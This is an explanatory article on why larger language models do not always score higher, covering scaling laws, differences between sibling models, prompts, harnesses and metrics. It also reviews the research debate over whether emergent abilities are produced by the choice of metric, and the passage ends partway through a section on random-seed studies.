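# Model Size, Prompts and Metrics: Why Larger Language Models Do Not Always Score Higher

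## What is compared when a large model is compared with a small one

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, and by adding one piece after another it can write an answer, a computer program or a command to other software. Developers usually release these models in several sizes. The larger ones cost more to run and score higher on most tests. But on some tests the larger of two models scores lower, some prompts reverse which of the two does better, and some skills seem to be missing from all the smaller models and then appear in a large one. How to interpret these cases depends a good deal on exactly what the tester compared.

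### Size and loss

People who call a model large usually mean that it has many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Two years later, Google's PaLM had 540 billion. "Large" can also refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues link the two with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works backwards from the error to correct the parameters.

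Two models can differ in size by one measure and be about the same size by the other. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion, but Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that the two used similar amounts of training compute. By the rule above, Chinchilla must have trained on about four times as many tokens. A chart of scores against size will therefore look different depending on whether the horizontal axis shows parameters or compute.

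In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and carries the same information.

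Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls very regularly as models grow. In its simplest form their law is

L(N) = (c/N)^a

with a ≈ 0.076 and c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13, for models that have ample data and train until they stop improving. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of about 2.3, or a perplexity of 10: on average the model is as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick among ten equally likely ones. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and brings the perplexity down to about 8.9. The exponent is small, so progress by size alone is expensive. Halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large.

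The law has limits even as a description of loss. The constant c depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. Text is never perfectly predictable, so a common refinement adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this version and treats it as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Researchers also usually fit such laws while holding architecture and training data constant, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) explains. Models on the market seldom meet that condition.

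More important here, the law predicts loss, not performance on any one task. Loss is an average over every token in a large sample of text, so a model can get better at predicting most tokens while getting no better, or worse, at the few that determine whether it answers a certain kind of question correctly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the resulting pattern, in which averages over many tasks follow smooth curves while single tasks improve, level off or deteriorate.

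To estimate how common irregular cases are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple function of the loss. They did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, the score fell with scale (inverse scaling), rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly, as in emergent abilities. The 39% includes only tasks on which improvement was smooth enough to predict. Larger models still did better on some of the others, including those with a sudden jump.

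A second result in the same paper matters more for comparisons of size. Another group had also run ten of the tasks, and on three of them its results showed a different trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down as scale increased in one set of experiments and followed a clean curve in the other. The two groups had used different architectures, task formatting and numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues did not establish which of these differences was responsible, but using a test with the same name evidently does not guarantee the same relation between scale and score.

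Loss can still be a useful guide to capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that the two correspond well as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even when the architecture changes. The correspondence is much less reliable between models from different developers, who train on different data and split text into tokens differently.

### Families and siblings

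The natural way to study size is to compare models from one family. A family is a set of models, called siblings, that one developer releases in several sizes under one name and generation. OpenAI's GPT-6 family of September 2026, for example, consists of Astra, the most capable and most expensive, and the cheaper Sol and Luna.

Comparing models from the same family removes many differences, but size is never the only one left, partly because training compute depends on both parameters and training tokens (C ≈ 6ND). A larger model uses more compute than a smaller one when trained on the same number of tokens, and must train on fewer tokens to use the same compute. Many of the families that Wei and colleagues surveyed kept the number of training examples fixed, so their larger members had both more parameters and more training compute.

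Commercial siblings can differ in other ways. The developer may train the small model on a different mix of data. It may distill the small model, training it on the outputs of a larger one, so that it picks up behaviors it would not have learned from raw text. It may also compress one sibling for serving, typically by storing the parameters at lower precision, so that customers use a slightly different model from the one that was trained. Siblings can also differ in post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining. It consists of practice on instructions and conversations, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked.

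Post-training can change a model's scores substantially without any change to its pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If a developer gave one model in a family more post-training than another, a gap in their scores could come from that difference and have little to do with parameter count.

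For most commercial families, outsiders cannot separate these causes. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI says it trained the two smaller models "with similar methods" to those used for Astra, which does not rule out any of the differences above. Outsiders often have to use price as a rough proxy for size. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra did, but nobody outside the company can tell from this whether the model shrank, the hardware improved or OpenAI accepted a lower margin. Where later comparisons involve models of undisclosed size, "larger" means the model that its developer sells as the bigger and more capable one in the family.

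### What else goes into a score

A model responds to a text called a prompt. The prompt includes the instructions, any worked examples, and the format, such as whether answer options are labelled with letters or numbers and where the line breaks fall. Many applications add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user usually does not see.

In an agentic task, the model works over several steps, using tools and reacting to their results. It might open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out the actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness puts the prompt together, calls the tools, keeps track of what has happened and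 feeds the results back to the model until the task ends. It therefore supplies much of the model's input, and the line between prompt and harness is not always clear.

Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer or act. More effort uses more tokens and costs more money. Testers now routinely report this setting along with the harness. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a score of 67 on the firm's coding index for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and 70 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. These scores compare two pairs of model and harness, and it is unknown how the models would compare if they swapped harnesses.

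The last element is the metric, the rule that turns output into a score. Exact match, a simple metric, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. An index that combines several tests is also a metric. The current Intelligence Index draws on nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The choice of metric can determine which model ranks higher. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall capability index of the research group Epoch AI, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the version built from software engineering tests.

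For a given task, then, a score is a function of five things:

S(model, prompt, harness, effort, metric)

The notation helps show what the claim "the larger model is better" leaves out. The claim compares two values of S that differ in the first entry, but it has no definite meaning until the other four entries are specified.

An invented example shows how much can depend on them. Two sibling models, Large and Small, read 100 invoices and report the total due. Large finds the correct total on 90 invoices and Small on 75, but Large tends to answer in full sentences. Prompt A asks "What is the total due?" and prompt B adds "Reply with the number only." Neither model has tools, and effort is the same throughout.

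| Prompt | Metric | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exact match | 50 | 70 |
| B | Exact match | 88 | 72 |
| A | Correct number anywhere in the reply | 90 | 75 |

With prompt A and exact match, the smaller model wins by 20 points. Changing either the prompt or the metric puts the larger model ahead by about 15 points, though neither model's ability to read invoices has changed. The top row correctly shows that Small is the better choice for a company that cannot change the prompt and whose accounting software accepts only bare numbers, but it does not show that Small reads invoices better in general. Evaluators must also choose between giving both models the same prompt and giving each the prompt that suits it best. A shared prompt may be less fair than it looks if someone wrote it with one of the two models in mind.

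### Size and generation

Comparing models released at different times can also confuse the effect of size with that of progress between generations. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, a small model that scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, on par with the earlier, larger GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger model released at the same time, scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, so it was also about 5 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol. The small model's match with the older Astra shows progress in how OpenAI builds models, but it is not evidence that size has stopped mattering.

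The newer small model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the older large one, GPT-6 Astra, overall but not on every metric. On the coding index, with the same harness and at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 2 points lower than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). If the coding index did not change in the meantime, GPT-6.2 Sol was about 5 points behind GPT-6 Astra in coding.

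The published gap between the same two models can change. On September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index. By the end of the month, after a revision of the index, Astra led by 6 points according to the published differences.

A newer model may be better than an older one for reasons that have nothing to do with size, so a test of size should compare models of the same generation where possible. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, all measured on the same sample of unseen code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Yet the models became far more capable during those slower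 years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss although almost three years separate them, and attributes nearly all the progress between them to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Three questions remain. When an ability appears suddenly as models grow, has something in the models changed abruptly, or does the metric make gradual progress look abrupt? When does a larger model score lower than a smaller one from the same family, especially on agentic tasks, and does the result hold under a different harness or effort setting? Does a prompt tuned for one model still work with another?

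## Emergent abilities and the argument that the metric creates them

OpenAI built its 2020 language model, GPT-3, in eight sizes. On three-digit addition, the 6.7-billion-parameter version got 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), contrasts these figures with the loss, which fell steadily as models grew. Researchers disagree about whether something abrupt happened in the largest model or whether the scoring made steady progress look abrupt.

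### The claim of 2022

Wei and colleagues gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. They plot scores against scale, usually measured by training compute. The score for an emergent ability stays near chance, the level expected from random guessing, until scale reaches some threshold, and then rises well above chance. They also call a technique emergent if it helps only large models, as chain-of-thought prompting does. "Near chance" has no exact cut-off, so two of the researchers manually sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors, and kept only the labels they agreed on.

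Some of their cases appear below, with the training compute of the models on either side of each jump. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Test | Family | Last model near chance | First model above it | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^22 operations | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 | 2 |
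| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10^23 | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10^22 | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.5 × 10^21 | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 |

The last column helps in judging whether a jump was sudden. Gopher has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so its MMLU score could have risen gradually over the 43-fold range of compute between them and the plot would look the same. The range is much narrower for the GPT-3 arithmetic result.

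Results on the Word in Context benchmark show why the claim attracted attention. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. PaLM had the same general design, but its largest version did better than guessing. Anyone who had judged the approach by the earlier scores would have given up on it too early.

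However, the threshold for an ability can vary between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM, with 62 billion parameters and less training compute, scored above chance while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this.

They infer from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating" from smaller models. This is nearly true by definition, because if all the small models score at chance, extrapolating from them gives another chance-level score. But a different measurement on the small models might still have given a warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) point out that the claim of emergence has two parts, and they dispute both. The first is that the change is sharp,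 and the second is that nobody can foresee the scale at which it happens.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Their explanation is that models improve gradually and that certain metrics turn this improvement into a jump. It starts from the smooth decline in loss. Suppose the loss per token on a task follows the same kind of law as pretraining loss, (c/N)^a for a model with N parameters, though with its own values of c and a. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p of the correct token, this means that

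p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a)

This probability rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and another smooth decline would work equally well.

Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting them all right is about

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is a more forgiving metric. It counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model makes only replacement errors, the expected count is about

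token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens the two metrics give these values:

| Chance of a correct token, p | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, errors per answer fall from five to two, yet exact match reaches only 11%. Eliminating most of the remaining two errors then adds 79 points. The ability would therefore seem to appear late and fast on a plot of exact match, even though edit distance for the same models would improve steadily.

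Token errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The argument doesn't need independence for a single question with one acceptable answer, because the chance that a model, sampling at random, writes that answer is exactly the product of the chances of each token given the correct tokens before it. But using one average p for every position and every question can give the wrong result. Suppose that answers are ten tokens long, and that the model gets each token right with certainty on half the questions and with probability 0.80 on the other half. The average p is 0.90, for which the formula gives an exact match of 35%, but the true figure is 55%. A change in how errors are distributed can therefore change exact match even if average token accuracy stays the same.

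A second gap is how quickly the loss falls on the task, which determines how much improvement there is for the metric to magnify. GPT-3's addition scores can be used to estimate this rate roughly. If all sums are equally hard, the negative logarithm of the exact-match score is the loss on the whole answer. It drops from 2.5 at a score of 8% to 0.22 at 80%, an 11-fold fall for a 13-fold increase in parameters, which corresponds to an exponent a of about 0.93. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for ordinary text. At that rate, the largest GPT-3 would have scored only about 13% on these sums. Schaeffer and colleagues do not assume that the two rates are equal, so the estimate does not contradict them. But it does mean that exact match and the slow decline of pretraining loss cannot produce the jump by themselves, and that the models' arithmetic must have improved much faster than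 their general prediction of text.

### Three tests of the explanation

For their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. They scored the same outputs by both metrics, so the metric was the only one of the five things that determine a score that changed. Performance rose abruptly by exact match for answers of four or five digits, but improved steadily by token edit distance.

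The formulas also predict that, as answers get longer, exact match will fall by roughly the same factor for each extra token, while edit distance will grow roughly in proportion to length. Both predictions held approximately. This is better evidence than the smooth curves, because judging smoothness from four models that span a 500-fold range of sizes is largely subjective. It also suggests that treating token errors as independent is a tolerable approximation for these sums.

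Berti and colleagues are not convinced by the smooth curves, several of which look irregular to them, and they doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but under edit distance this is a single-token error. The objection is fair if the question is whether the model can add. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the outputs were getting closer to the correct strings before exact-match scores rose much.

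The second test was a survey of published results on BIG-Bench. To find possible jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues used an existing "emergence score", which divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a model family by the typical difference in score between neighboring sizes. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under only four metrics. Two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

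If an ability appeared suddenly in a model, most sensible metrics should show it, so the concentration in two of them is some evidence that the metrics create the apparent emergence. How strong that evidence is depends on how many tasks use those two metrics, since more findings of every kind will involve a widely used metric. Berti and colleagues also consider the cut-off for emergence, a score above 100, too strict. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

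After the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues checked their argument directly on the public BIG-Bench outputs of Google's LaMDA models. They took tasks on which the multiple-choice grade jumped with model size and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. The jumps disappeared under the new metric. According to Berti and colleagues, however, the check covered only three tasks, one of which had shown no emergence under the original metric either.

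In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced sudden abilities in small image-processing networks, for which nobody had reported any. Some networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined the score as the share of images whose error fell below a fixed cut-off, and the networks seemed to acquire the skill all at once. Networks that classify handwritten characters produced similar curves when the researchers gave credit only if every image in a group was classified correctly.

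These experiments prove that a metric can create the appearance of emergence, but not that it did so in any particular language model, where a real change and a distorting metric could occur together. The paper states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

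### Success rates too low to register

A small test set can make a slow improvement look like no improvement. A test with 100 questions cannot record a score between 0 and 1%. In the table above, a model with p = 0.50 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a ten-token answer right, so it will score zero on such a test about 90% of the time. At p = 0.60 the true success rate is six times as high, but the model will still score zero more than half the time. A plot can therefore show both models at zero even though the second is much closer to doing the task.

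Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for the two arithmetic tasks and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance. On the logarithmic axis they used to plot the results, the rise looks gradual. Berti and colleagues object that this axis hides the jump, since accuracy on the longer answers still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% between the later models. Both descriptions are correct. The small models had some ability, which undermines a literal reading of "not present in smaller models", but the largest model was far more useful than the next largest.

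When success is very rare, a test needs a great many more questions to detect it. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead let a model try the same question repeatedly, up to 100,000 times, until it succeeded once or twice. They estimated the success rate by dividing successes by attempts, and measured rates of around one in 100,000 in models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero.

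If the loss on an answer follows a power law, then log(−log(success rate)) plotted against the logarithm of model size is a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted such lines to their success rates on individual questions, and predicted how a model with 2.4 billion would do.

| Test and training data | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error |
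|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first data mix | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second data mix | 4.402% | 4.279% | 3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (name a film from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% figure, but the other three figures are more representative. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest. Still, Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, and a forecast within a fifth of the true value contradicts the view that small models provide no information about it.

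The same kind of straight line fits the GPT-3 addition scores quite well. A line through 1% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion predicts 79% at 175 billion, and the actual score was 80%. The agreement is partly luck, because rounding in the first two scores alone would allow any prediction between about 68% and 88%. This is also a single case, calculated after the result was known. But it shows that a score of 1% can be very useful for predicting larger models' scores when the next smaller models score zero.

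Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, and on five of them success accelerated relative to the law. They proved that multiplying the success rates of several steps cannot cause this acceleration. If each step follows the law, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one eventually limits the combined rate, which therefore follows the law or falls behind it. On those five tasks, the p^L argument accounts for a steep curve but not for the acceleration. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as models grow. A curve based on two such mechanisms fits the data, though they describe their check of this idea as superficial.

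The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, and this hides any tiny improvement.

### What happens among the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because a one-letter answer has no long chain of tokens whose probabilities multiply. The 2023 paper explains that the score is a step, since a model earns nothing until the correct option becomes the most probable and then earns full credit. Schaeffer returned to these tests a year later with a different group and found that the step was only part of the problem.

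In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of openly available models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice tests. They traced each step in calculating a score. The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer among everything it might write next. The evaluation software converts this to an ordinary probability, discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It then marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

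At each stage, the researchers measured how closely each question's result correlated with training compute across a model family. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Only about 40% did after the rescaling, and marking answers right or wrong, the final stage, weakened the correlation further. Most of the loss therefore happened before the step that the 2023 paper identified as the cause.

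Rescaling does the damage because it brings in the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 will be right if the other three have 0.20 each, and wrong if one of them has 0.60. An invented pair of models shows what this can do to a comparison of sizes:

| | Correct option | Wrong options | Answer | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | Right | 0.48 |
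| Larger model | 0.45 | 0.50, 0.025, 0.025 | Wrong | 0.55 |

The larger model gives the correct option more probability and still gets the question wrong, because it has learned to rule out two of the wrong options faster than the most plausible one. The Brier score also gets worse, even though it is continuous, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In the experiments, using the Brier score did little or nothing to restore the relation with compute. This qualifies the 2023 paper, which described improvement under the Brier score as smooth and predictable. The average curve for a model family can be smooth even when it can't be calculated in advance from the probability of the correct answer.

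These shifts do not necessarily cancel out over a large test. Whether a shift matters depends on how close a wrong option was to overtaking the correct one, and the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that, on three BIG-Bench tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together over a range of sizes, then separated at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that, for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A forecast would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well, for each question, which they think may be possible but have not done.

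### When only a complete answer is useful

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied to the critics on his own site in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He writes that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37, even if it is closer than some other answers. If people care about exact match, a jump in exact match matters to them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this when they say that the best metric depends on human preferences.

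Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post that accepts much of the metric argument, compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from near zero to near certainty. That sudden change does not make the ability to clear it an illusion. The post adds that much real work resembles the hurdle because it consists of many steps that must all succeed. If a job has 100 steps and no chance to correct mistakes, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%.

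This objection is to the word "mirage", not to the mathematics. The word fits the inference that something inside the model must have changed abruptly, but it doesn't fit the change in what a customer can do with the model. If the customer needs every token right, that change is as sharp as exact match makes it look. For a customer who can use a nearly correct draft, edit distance may be the better guide.

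### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

The metric argument does show that small models can improve while still scoring zero, so a flat line of zeros does not show that a later rise was unforeseeable. Wei regards it as an open question whether anyone could have foreseen the rise. He would consider a smooth metric very significant if it could be used to predict exact match in a larger model, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

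To make such a forecast, a forecaster must extend the smooth measure to a model that does not exist yet and then convert the result into the score that matters. For short sums, the formula p^L does the conversion, and Hu and colleagues' results show that the whole procedure can work when the extrapolation is short. For multiple-choice tests, knowing the exact probability of the correct answer would not be enough to predict the score. For complex tasks, as Windows on Theory notes, people may not know how to break a task into predictable parts until someone has solved it. A developer could therefore predict the loss of a model with ten times the training compute and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

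In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine about 5,000 existing results with 2,000 new ones to estimate how high benchmark scores can go for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fit an S-shaped curve to the upper range of the scores. Such a curve can start flat and then rise steeply, so it can fit a sharp increase once there are models on both sides of it. But the curve describes what the better models achieve at each level of compute, and the next model in a particular family may score very differently. The curve is also built so that it can only rise, so it can't represent a task on which more compute makes models worse.

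### Whether the loss on the task is smooth

The argument so far depends on its first premise, that loss falls smoothly. Most of the evidence for this is loss averaged over large amounts of text, but the derivation needs the loss on the answers to a single task. In 2022, before the critics wrote, Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks where small LaMDA models scored near chance, and found that loss on the correct answers was already falling as model size increased. This supports the metric argument, and Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that exact match can disguise gradual improvement as emergence.

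The same plots contain some evidence against this argument. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. Wei later singled out one of these tasks, transcribing text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a large kink that he considers hard to predict from the smaller models.

Wei and colleagues also rescored three written tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared under all of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because partial credit does not make a metric linear. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, multiplies the overlap scores for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence can score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer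 and colleagues, BLEU fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%.

The kink in the loss is harder to dismiss, because the whole derivation starts from the assumption that loss falls smoothly. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that the dispute over metrics misses the real issue, which is how the network's internal dynamics change. A smooth loss would not settle that question either, because an average over many tokens and questions can fall steadily while individual skills appear abruptly at different model sizes.

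## Sudden changes that remain under a smooth metric

People who call an ability emergent may mean that the score jumps as models grow, that nobody could have used smaller models to forecast the jump, or that a new mechanism has formed inside the larger model. The dispute conflates these three claims, although each can be true without the other two.

A score can jump without any unusual change in the model, as exact match does on long answers. If the chance of a correct token follows a known curve, a forecaster can predict the jump, and the model needs no new mechanism to produce it. A forecast can fail even when there is no jump. For example, scores on a multiple-choice test may vary by a few points as the wrong options gain and lose probability. A new mechanism can also form without visibly changing the overall score if it helps with only a tiny share of the text.

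The metric argument mainly concerns sudden jumps in scores. Jumps that persisted under metrics that give credit for gradual progress would seriously weaken it, and several groups have looked for such cases.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, ran 12 tests on every copy, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. The models shared the same training text, tokenization and architecture, so their losses were comparable.

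On eight tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. At a given loss, models of all three sizes scored about the same.

Parameter count therefore affected scores only through the loss. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the threshold after 3 trillion tokens. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models for much shorter periods, including one with 6 billion parameters that saw 250 billion tokens, and all of these stayed near chance on the four hard tests. The smaller model beat the larger one because it had about three times the training compute. Du and colleagues propose a new definition in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss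 lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it.

In a family whose members all train on the same number of tokens, a threshold in loss is also a threshold in size. If the loss is a floor plus (c/N)^a, it drops below a threshold t once

N > c × (t − floor)^(−1/a)

Since a is small, the required number of parameters depends heavily on t. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 and no floor, lowering t from 2.2 to 2.1 raises that number by a factor of about 1.8.

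To test whether the metric caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. Both measures are continuous and showed the same turning point. The Brier score also improved before that point, but Du and colleagues do not count this as progress. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 on a four-option test with evenly spread answers. One that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. The second looks twice as good, though neither model's output depends on the question. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models and the jumps vanished. They read the scale on those plots as showing that only the largest LaMDA did better than uniform guessing.

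A defender of the metric account has several answers. Du and colleagues found a bend followed by a gradual climb in scores, which is less dramatic than a leap. They tried continuous metrics only on the two exams, so multiplying token probabilities could still explain the flat start on GSM8K, where a solution has many steps that must all be right. On the exams, a model may know a fact before it can match that fact to the right letter. Earlier work cited by Du and colleagues found that the perplexity of the correct answers improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks.

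They reply to this last point that the perplexity of the wrong answers was falling too, much as Wei and colleagues had seen on three BIG-Bench tasks, so the smooth measure does not show whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the ability in question is choosing the right answer, the bend in the exam results is hard to attribute to the metric. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a probability-based metric, in a different set of models.

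### The same model trained hundreds of times

Du and colleagues trained each of their three main models once, as is usual. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of very small models. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the initial values of the parameters and the order of the training data. At each size, they trained 200 copies to add numbers and 250 to count from one number to another. They then tested the copies on longer problems than any in training. For addition, training problems had up to 35 digits and test problems had 40.

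At many model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer problems and one that mostly could not, with few in between. As models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the average over all copies rose more smoothly because the share of successful copies grew gradually.

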